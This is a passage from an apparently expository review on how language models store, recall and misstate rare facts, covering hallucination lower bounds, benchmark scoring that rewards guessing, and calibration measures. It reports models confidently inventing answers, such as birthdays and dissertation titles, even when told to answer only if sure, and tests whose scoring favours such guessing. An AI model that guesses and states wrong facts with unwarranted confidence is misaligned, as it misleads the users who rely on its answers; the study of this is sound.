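The definitions in WikiProfile widen the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 85% chance of passing each question about a rare one, whether or not the question includes the passage. If the results are independent, the model will encode 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, but know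 81% and 52%. The gap between popular and rare facts is then 2 points for encoding and 29 for recall, even though the passages did not make the questions easier.

Results on the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. GPT-5 also failed to answer both direct questions for 17% of the facts it had encoded, so reverse questions are not the only cause. Whether a model had encoded a fact strongly predicted whether thinking would recover it, which would be surprising if the passage questions measured nothing distinct. The finding that models store facts they can't recall therefore looks sound, but the size of the gap between rare and popular facts depends heavily on the scoring. Calderon and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other values for the 0.5 threshold, but changing the threshold does not test the choice of "any" for one definition and "all" for the other.

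A passage can also help a model infer an answer it has not stored. One WikiProfile passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, lists three of its members and their previous band, and stops before the bassist's name. The team tried to choose completions that are hard to guess and turned thinking off for this test, but a model can still use such clues without writing out its reasoning.

Even when a model completes a passage without inferring the missing fact, it may only be reciting the text. By WikiProfile's definitions, Allen-Zhu and Li's models would have encoded nearly all their facts and known very few. More varied pretraining text fixed this, so a "recall failure" can come from how the model stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining corpus and improving later training and the use of thinking.

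### Two depths of rarity

The facts classed as rare in WikiProfile are not very rare. They come from the least-viewed fifth of a sample of Wikipedia pages, and the team looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded. Developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data, and the paper describes it as a source of relatively prominent facts.

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests much rarer facts. On the last and most obscure of its seven tiers, the best models answered only 22 to 28% of questions correctly, and they probably guessed some of those answers. Thinking helped most on the third and fourth tiers and not at all on the seventh. If models had stored the most obscure facts but could not recall them, thinking should have recovered at least a few. Li did not test whether models could complete a source text, so this is indirect evidence that the facts are missing.

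The two sets of results do not conflict, because they concern facts of different rarity. The largest models have encoded most facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but often fail to recall them, while many facts about a researcher with a few dozen citations, for example, are probably not in their weights. Small models can lack even facts that large ones store but struggle to recall; Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters encoded only 43% of the WikiProfile facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that further gains in accuracy may come less from larger models and more from better use of what models have stored. That may hold for facts like those in WikiProfile, but not for facts that a model never stored.

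## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

When a model has no usable record of a fact, it usually answers anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

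Researchers give two reasons why models guess. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text in which a date nearly always follows "was born on", even when the model has no way of knowing which date. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that answer.

### A lower limit on errors

Developers pretrain a base model, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. The first reason models guess is that pretraining rewards the base model for giving each continuation the probability it has in real text. If the corpus never states a person's birthday, the model predicts best by spreading its probability over all 365 dates. But when it writes a sentence stating the birthday, it has to pick one date, and 364 of the 365 are wrong.

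How often this happens depends on how much the corpus leaves out. Statisticians estimate how much is missing with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The probability that the next observation will be new is about equal to the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If any one observation were removed, the rest would lack it only if it had occurred once, so this share is how often an observation would have been new to a collection of all the others.

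Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive the first version of the limit. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, M is the number of singletons divided by n, F is the number of true statements of the kind in question and H is the number of plausible false ones. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, that each states at most one fact, and that none contains an error. The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. One of their examples is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and when.

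This version covers only text that a model writes unprompted. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and to training text that sometimes replies "I don't know":

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, S is the number of questions that they answer exactly once, divided by N, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all answers it considers more than 1/E likely and how often those answers occur in real text.

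Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that gave this group too much or too little probability could lower its loss by rescaling that probability. A small δ is only a weak form of calibration, since a model that rated every possible statement equally probable would have one and still be wrong nearly all the time. If a model always replied "I don't know" to questions that real text answers, its δ would be close to 1, and the formula would put no lower limit on its error rate.

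The proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. The model is given a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and accepts those it rates as more probable than 1/E. Kalai and colleagues showed that the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on this test, apart from small corrections. For a birthday it has not seen, the model rates the true date as no more probable than the false ones, so it rejects them all and misclassifies the true half of the mixture. Its error rate on the test is therefore one half, which means it is wrong almost every time it writes a date.

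### Ten thousand birthdays

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday it states only once, so S is 0.2. By the Good–Turing estimate, one in five further statements from the same source would concern someone new. If questions arrive in the same proportions, a base model has not seen the birthday it needs for one question in five, and its guess is right once in 365 times. It answers about 19.9% of all questions wrongly, even if it remembers every birthday it has read.

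The formula does not guarantee this for such a small corpus, because its third term, (35 + 6 × 9.21)/100, or 0.90, pushes the limit below zero. With the same share of singletons, the limit is 7.7% for a million statements and 18.0% for 100 million, in each case minus δ. The limit for 100 million is nearly exact, because a companion result shows that some calibrated model errs on at most 20.1% of questions. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version gives no useful limit for birthdays at any corpus size, because 300 × 1/364 is 0.82. It is useful only for facts with far more possible wrong versions.

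The errors in this example concern people the corpus left out. The 2,000 singletons only indicate how many such people there are. The model has read the singletons' birthdays and could in principle remember them. In practice, models forget most of what they read once, so they make mistakes about these 2,000 people as well.

The result also depends on counting statements rather than people. If the corpus gave the birthdays of 2,000 people once and of another 8,000 people ten times each, it would contain 82,000 statements and S would be only 2.4%. Users also don't ask about people in proportion to how often texts mention them. Someone researching a family's history asks mostly about obscure people and would get far more wrong answers than the formula suggests.

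### What the limit leaves out

Country capitals appear so often that S is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But the formula also sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear only two or twenty times. Kalai and Vempala expected published articles to appear more than once, since CVs, web pages and catalogues all list them, and concluded that pretraining gives a model no statistical reason to invent references. Models invent them anyway, often by filling in a template. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause. Forgetting is probably another, since experiments by Chang and colleagues imply that a model may need to read a fact a dozen or more times to keep it. The formula gives the minimum error rate for a learner with a perfect memory, and much of real models' error on rare facts is above that minimum.

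The limit doesn't apply to facts that a model can work out from a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger. Many facts fall between arbitrary and rule-bound. For example, the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day is easy to predict.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. Several writers have argued that it is inevitable in general, as the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper also seems to suggest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, says that hallucination is not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. For example, a program that looked up questions in a fixed database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would decline many questions that have answers. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for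 broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

A system that searches documents outside its training text also escapes the limit, because it has information that the formula does not count.

### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated and had each model generate 10,000 new ones. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false records can rise more slowly than the share of singletons because the formula subtracts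 miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns trained small language models (versions of T5 and GPT-2) further on invented biographies, and these models also hallucinated less when fewer facts were singletons. But the size of the effect varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the formula as a guide rather than an equation. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

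Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. This cut hallucinations by about 40% in the smallest T5 model. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8 to 10%. These figures count false statements that a model produces unprompted. Repetition makes a model more likely to produce facts it has learned well, but it barely changed the T5 model's accuracy on questions about particular people. The technique would therefore do little for someone who asks about a rare fact.

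### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests reward guessing. They report the share of questions a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On 100 birthday questions, a model that knows 80 answers and guesses the rest scores 80.05 on average, compared with 80 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest.

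*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examines ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, that reply may score lower than an answer with factual errors. The paper also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The table gives the results as percentages of questions.

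| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told that only correct answers count | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that guessing can raise their score, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower score on the plain questions came from abstaining.

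Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, training methods and models by such scores, and so end up favouring models that guess. They argue from incentives and did not trace how any developer made its choices. Badhe and colleagues describe an opposite pressure, in which post-training teaches models to hedge or decline obscure questions to avoid the penalty for an error. Both outcomes occur. GPT-5-mini abstained far more than o4-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more of Li's fifth-tier questions than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Under the usual scoring, a model that abstains scores lower than it would by guessing, but some developers evidently accept this.

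Kalai and colleagues argue that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because searches sometimes fail and the scoring then still rewards a guess.

#### Charging for wrong answers

They propose instead that a test's instructions should include a threshold t and a rule to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model whose answer is right with probability p can then expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75.

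| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

On the 100 birthday questions, the model that abstains still scores 80, while the one that guesses falls to about 20. Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties for wrong answers. The proposal newly puts the rule in the question, so the model can take it into account, and does this in the main tests rather than in separate tests of hallucination.

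Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

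Under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. Models abstained more when told the stakes, but not nearly enough, so a change in scoring can help only to the extent that a model can tell which facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

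### Which wrong answer a model gives

Wrong answers usually draw on something the model has learned. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT invented a title about machine learning, with the right university and a date one year late. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another, from MIT in 2007. All three titles would suit a machine learning researcher.

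Badhe and colleagues attribute such answers to the pretraining objective. When a model is unsure, it often lowers its loss by predicting a common continuation instead of the rare correct one. For someone born in eighteenth-century France, for example, "peasant" is a safer prediction than any particular identity. Common ways of generating text add to the problem by excluding the least probable words, which may include the correct answer.

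Sometimes a popular fact displaces a related rare one, which researchers call knowledge overshadowing. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones they have stored. GPT-4's attribution of the 1996 thriller *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk fits this description, as does Gemma 2's answer that BMW makes the Volvo B58.

Overshadowing can make a model repeat the same wrong answer, unlike the ignorance in the birthday example. The formula assumes that, for an unseen fact, every answer is equally likely to be correct, so a model's guesses should vary between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates did. Two random guesses at a birthday agree only once in 365 times, so the safeguard of answering twice would catch nearly all wrong guesses. But Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, so two attempts would both produce "BMW"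 about 58% of the time, and the safeguard would miss the error.

### Recognising a name

Models have some internal information about which things they know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found it using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state down into a small number of active features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states, and some features indicate whether the model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film.

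By changing the model's internal state along these directions, the researchers could make it refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. They had trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model made from it, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. The directions disrupt the parts of the network that normally carry an entity's attributes to the position where the model produces its answer.

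This signal relates to the entity as a whole, but a question is usually about a single fact. A name could therefore be familiar enough to prevent a refusal even though the model has stored little else about the person. This would fit the errors that Llama 3 made about popular subjects. A model would also be more likely to decline a question about a name it has never encountered than one about a name it has encountered often without learning the requested fact.

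## Whether a model's confidence falls with its accuracy

Errors about rare facts do less harm if the model signals that it may be wrong, because a reader can then check the answer before relying on it. The signal works only if the model's confidence falls about as much as its accuracy on rare questions. In most studies, confidence falls much less.

### Calibration error

Researchers usually obtain a confidence figure in one of three ways. They ask the model to state one, read the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer (token probability), or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. To compare these figures with the results, they sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

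ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accuracyₘ is the share of those that are right, and confidenceₘ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

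A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be overconfident on rare facts. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions about common facts and 1,000 about rare ones, giving every answer 65% confidence. If it gets 95% of the common questions and 35% of the rare ones right, its overall accuracy is also 65%. Because all the answers fall into one confidence bin, the ECE is zero, even though the model is underconfident by 30 points on the common questions and overconfident by 30 points on the rare ones.

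### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibration also leaves out whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of that is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Three models with the same accuracy as in the example can score very differently:

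| Confidence on common questions | Confidence on rare questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 35% | 0 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident about rare facts. When it reports 85% confidence, it is right about 35% of the time. Its confidence is still useful, because a reader who knows this can correct for it. Such a correction doesn't help with the model in the first row, which gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

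Even if a model's confidence ranks its answers perfectly, its overall accuracy limits how reliable the selected answers can be. If a model is right on a share p of questions and answers only the share c about which it is most confident, its accuracy on those can't exceed p/c, even if they include every question it gets right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applied this limit to the diagnosis of rare diseases from patients' symptoms. Eight small open models put the correct disease first in about 40% of cases when it affected at least 1 person in 100,000, but in at most 4.6% of cases when it was rarer. If such a model answered only its most confident tenth of the rarer cases, at most 46% of those answers could be right. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, reached 22.4% on the rarer cases with reasoning, so the limit would allow every answer in its most confident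 tenth to be right.

The small models' stated confidence stayed far too high on the rarest diseases. Their confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC ranging from near chance to 0.90, the latter for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which resembles the last row of the table. The study sorts diseases by how many people have them, not by how often texts mention them. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in the corpus, the gap in accuracy remained, but they had too few pairs to rule out frequency as the cause.

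### Confidence on popular and unpopular subjects

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence on questions from Wikidata about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Films were the most popular subjects and players the least, based on how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. The table gives accuracy, with average token probability in brackets, both in percent.

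| Model | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94.2 (98.6) | 71.9 (94.7) | 35.0 (79.1) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 71.5 (90.4) | 36.4 (79.0) | 13.4 (60.1) |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 43.7 (87.7) | 18.5 (84.4) | 7.8 (79.7) |

ChatGPT's confidence fell much less than its accuracy. From the questions about films to those about basketball players, its accuracy dropped by 59 points and its confidence by 20, so its overconfidence grew from 4 points to 44. The three question sets also cover different kinds of fact, so popularity may not account for the whole difference.

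Ni and colleagues then looked only at wrong answers. A model's confidence in a wrong answer had little to do with how popular the question's subject was. On films and songs, the correlation was at most about 0.1 after controlling for the popularity of the answer and for how often Wikipedia mentions the subject and answer together. Confidence correlated more strongly with how often the two were mentioned together, at 0.14 to 0.66. For instance, a model may confidently name a film's producer as its director because the producer's name often appears with the film's. Larger Qwen2.5 models showed the same pattern as smaller ones.

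For basketball players, the link with shared mentions disappeared, probably because few documents mention a player together with a birthplace. Most wrong answers about players named cities better known than the right one. ChatGPT repeated the same cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

#### Correcting confidence with popularity

Popularity can also help correct overconfidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from its token probability and the three popularity measures. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

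Most of the improvement in ECE came from correcting the model's overconfidence. The same kind of network trained on token probability alone, without popularity, lowered ECE to 0.052. Popularity did improve the ranking, as AUROC was 0.839 for the original probabilities, 0.840 after recalibration without popularity and 0.877 after the researchers added the count of shared mentions.

The gain was smaller on a kind of question the network had not trained on. Shared mentions raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.845, but ECE worsened slightly, from 0.137 to 0.147. Asking the model to estimate popularity helped less than using Wikipedia counts. The correction therefore works best where there are labelled examples of the same kind of question, which people working on obscure subjects seldom have.

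#### Studies that disagree

Other studies disagree about whether confidence changes with rarity at all. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models recommended products and stated their confidence. From the most popular quarter of target products to the least popular, the share of recommendations that existed in Amazon's catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude, but average confidence hardly changed. The researchers then discarded recommendations with low stated confidence to filter out invented products. Across 48 tests, this lowered the share of invented products by at most 1.65 points, and in 18 tests it raised the share.

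By contrast, *ComparisonQA* (2024) found that every model it tested was less certain and less accurate on questions about less frequent knowledge. *TailNLG* (2026), which had models turn database facts into sentences in three languages, found higher perplexity for rare entities than for famous ones. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, so this is evidence that token probabilities reflect rarity, though an unusual name makes a text less probable even if the model knows the facts about the entity.

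One possible explanation is that token probabilities fall with rarity while stated confidence does not. However, *ComparisonQA* used stated uncertainty for the commercial models and found that it also rose with rarity. The studies agree better than they seem to, because uncertainty can rise on rare questions but too little to match the fall in accuracy, as it did for the films, songs and basketball players.

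### Famous wrong options

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that, across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the option a model chose was obscure or famous. Accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular ones.

The figure of 0.03 owes a great deal to how the researchers built the questions:

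1. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, some famous and some obscure.
2. The researchers looked up the Wikipedia page views of every option and dropped any question that didn't have at least three wrong answers more popular than the right one.
3. For the "popular trap" version of each question, they used the three most popular wrong answers.
4. They divided each option's popularity by that of the most popular option in the same question, so the top option always scored 1.

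In a trap question, the most famous option is wrong by design, so an option in the top band, above 0.7, can be right only if the correct answer is nearly as famous as that wrong one. A program that always chose the least popular option would answer every trap question correctly. Accuracy on trap questions from one source did not decline steadily either. It was 46% for choices in the lowest band, 57% in the middle one and 4% in the highest.

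Famous wrong options did not make the questions harder overall. Averaged over all models and sources, accuracy was 43.8% with famous wrong options, 42.5% with randomly chosen ones and 43.3% in a version designed to make the right answer the most popular. We therefore can't learn from the study how confidence changes as subjects become rarer. It does show that models are about as confident in a famous wrong choice as in an obscure choice that is right nearly half the time. In another version, where "None of the above" was correct, models picked it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time.

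### Hard and easy questions

Rare questions are one kind of hard question, and people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for it, publishing their plan before they collected the data. Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

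LifeEval varies difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability, so the researchers don't need to know when any real person died. If the model guesses 82 and the margin is five years, the true probability is the sum of the chances of dying at each age from 77 to 87.

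The models' average stated confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence was higher for the wider margin, but it rose less than the true probability did. This can happen without any motive to appear certain, because confidence that only partly reflects difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

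The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five models trained to reason and 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, stated about the same confidence at every level of difficulty, so as the questions got harder, its overconfidence grew by almost as much as the true probability fell.

LifeEval is a favourable test for a reasoning model because the difficulty of guessing a death to within a year is obvious from the question. By contrast, a question about where a minor painter was born looks just like one about where Dante was born, so the model has to detect that it lacks the fact. Michael and colleagues show that reasoning models can adjust their confidence when a question is obviously hard, but the same models may still miss difficulty that comes from rarity.

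### Which confidence figure works best on rare items

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten ways of estimating confidence on PopQA, the question set that Mallen and colleagues built to include less famous subjects. The table shows five of them, averaged over ordinary instruction-following models and over reasoning models.

| Source of the confidence figure | ECE, instruction models | ECE, reasoning models | AUROC, instruction models | AUROC, reasoning models |
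|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Probability the model gives that its proposed answer is true | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Score from the model's attention | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Stated confidence, the only one of these measures that an ordinary user sees, did worst on calibration and nearly worst on ranking. The attention score was almost perfectly calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, much like the first model in the worked example. The classifier did well on both, which fits the evidence that models hold more information internally than they express.

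A small model's stated confidence can give almost no information about whether its answers are correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

Ni and colleagues compared all three main sources on their own questions. The last two columns give the share of answers each method correctly judged right or wrong. Chance is about 50% for most models because the researchers balanced the sets when accuracy was very high or very low.

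| Source | ECE, all sets | Correct judgements, films | Correct judgements, basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.356 | 81.9% | 68.7% |
| Agreement between samples | 0.150 | 79.3% | 67.2% |
| Model's own statement that it can answer | 0.371 | 65.0% | 58.0% |

Agreement between samples was far better calibrated than token probability and about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. All three sources of confidence separated them less well for the basketball players, who were the least popular subjects and the ones on which models made the most mistakes.

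Agreement between a model's repeated answers can also mislead on rare facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found cases where a model gave the same answer more than 80% of the time but was inconsistent on closely related questions. Answers that were inconsistent in this way tended to concern obscure subjects, with a median popularity of about 4 out of 10, compared with about 7 for consistent answers. Another language model rated the popularity, so these figures are rough. Knowledge overshadowing, as in Gemma 2's answer about the Volvo B58, can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer.

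#### Conflicting rankings

Researchers still disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure of a model's confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, including one that found token probability better for less common questions. It shows that which measure does better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

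Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probability in GPT-4o and two Llama models. But those models wrote out their reasoning first, and once a model has written that the answer is C, it gives "C" a very high probability in the final line, however uncertain it was earlier. The rare-disease study also found one model whose stated confidence ranked answers very well, although stated confidence ranked them poorly on PopQA. Token probability is probably the safer choice for short answers about rare things, but it is unavailable for some commercial models and needs recalibration before it can be read as the chance that an answer is correct.

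### Tests that count abstentions separately

A model's confidence can also show in whether it answers. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate wrong answers from declined questions, and it rewards guessing, so newer tests report several numbers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports accuracy over all questions, accuracy over the questions a model attempted, and the share it declined. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which equals 2C/(1 + A), where C is the share of questions answered correctly and A is the share attempted.

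F1 still rewards some guessing, because an extra guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model with an F1 of 0.60 should therefore answer whenever it is more than 30% sure.

Models can rank differently by the share of all questions they answer correctly and by their accuracy on the questions they attempt. On the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered a larger share of all questions correctly (57.0%) than GPT-5 did, but GPT-5 was right more often when it attempted an answer (64.3%). *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on over 100 questions that staff wrote about their own niche subjects. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered about 68% correctly, but DeepSeek-V3.1 got all the others wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4 got 16.7% wrong and declined to answer 14.7%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus,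 a smaller model, answered only 27.6% correctly, yet it declined just 2.6% and got 69.9% wrong.

Penalties for wrong answers change rankings even more. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored the 2024 results of eight models on the original SimpleQA, deducting one point for each error. GPT-4o, second on accuracy, fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. When the deduction was two points, the two models that declined the most questions ranked first and second. All eight models scored below zero under both rules, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

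The best models of late 2026 clearly do better than that. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

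Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly, but the answers it gives are more likely to be right.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the correct answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it answers no more than about half the questions correctly. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can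 reach a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question.

Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, which left its net score slightly lower. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic was surprised by how often the model answered confidently when it was unsure.

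A model that declines more questions isn't always better at choosing which ones to decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests models on Arctic science with multiple-choice questions, some of which have no right option and should be declined. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined about 1% of all questions. ChatGPT Astra declined 68.6% and had the highest accuracy of the models tested, but it also declined 63.0% of the questions that had a right option. If half the questions have no right option, Astra declined about 74% of those, only 11 points more.

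## Whether users can tell which questions concern rare knowledge

As facts become rarer, a model's confidence usually falls less than its accuracy, so users have to do some of the judging themselves. Someone with an obscure question has three things to judge: how often the fact appears in text, how often this model gets facts that rare right, and whether this particular answer is correct. A historian may know that only a parish newsletter records when a village chapel burned down, but not how well a particular model recalls facts that rare. Even if the historian knew that the model gets 30% of such questions right, that would not show whether the date it gave is correct.

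Few users can directly look up whether a question concerns rare knowledge. They judge by how the model did on other questions, how hard the question seems, or how the answer reads. For some subjects, they can also find a public count, such as citations or page views.

### What one answer suggests about another

People often learn what a model can do by trying it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used tests, covering academic and professional subjects and reasoning puzzles.

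In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds. They retrained it over seven rounds and collected 18,972 judgements in all.

People revised their estimates in predictable ways. Given the two questions and whether the first answer was right, BERT predicted who would revise with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A rule that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People were also more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances that BERT estimated at 46% and 32%.

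The results of Vafa and colleagues suggest why users can easily miss that a question concerns rare knowledge. People generalise partly by subject, and a single subject contains both famous and obscure facts. Someone who sees a model describe Dante's life correctly may then trust it about a minor Florentine poet. The study did not sort its questions by rarity, however.

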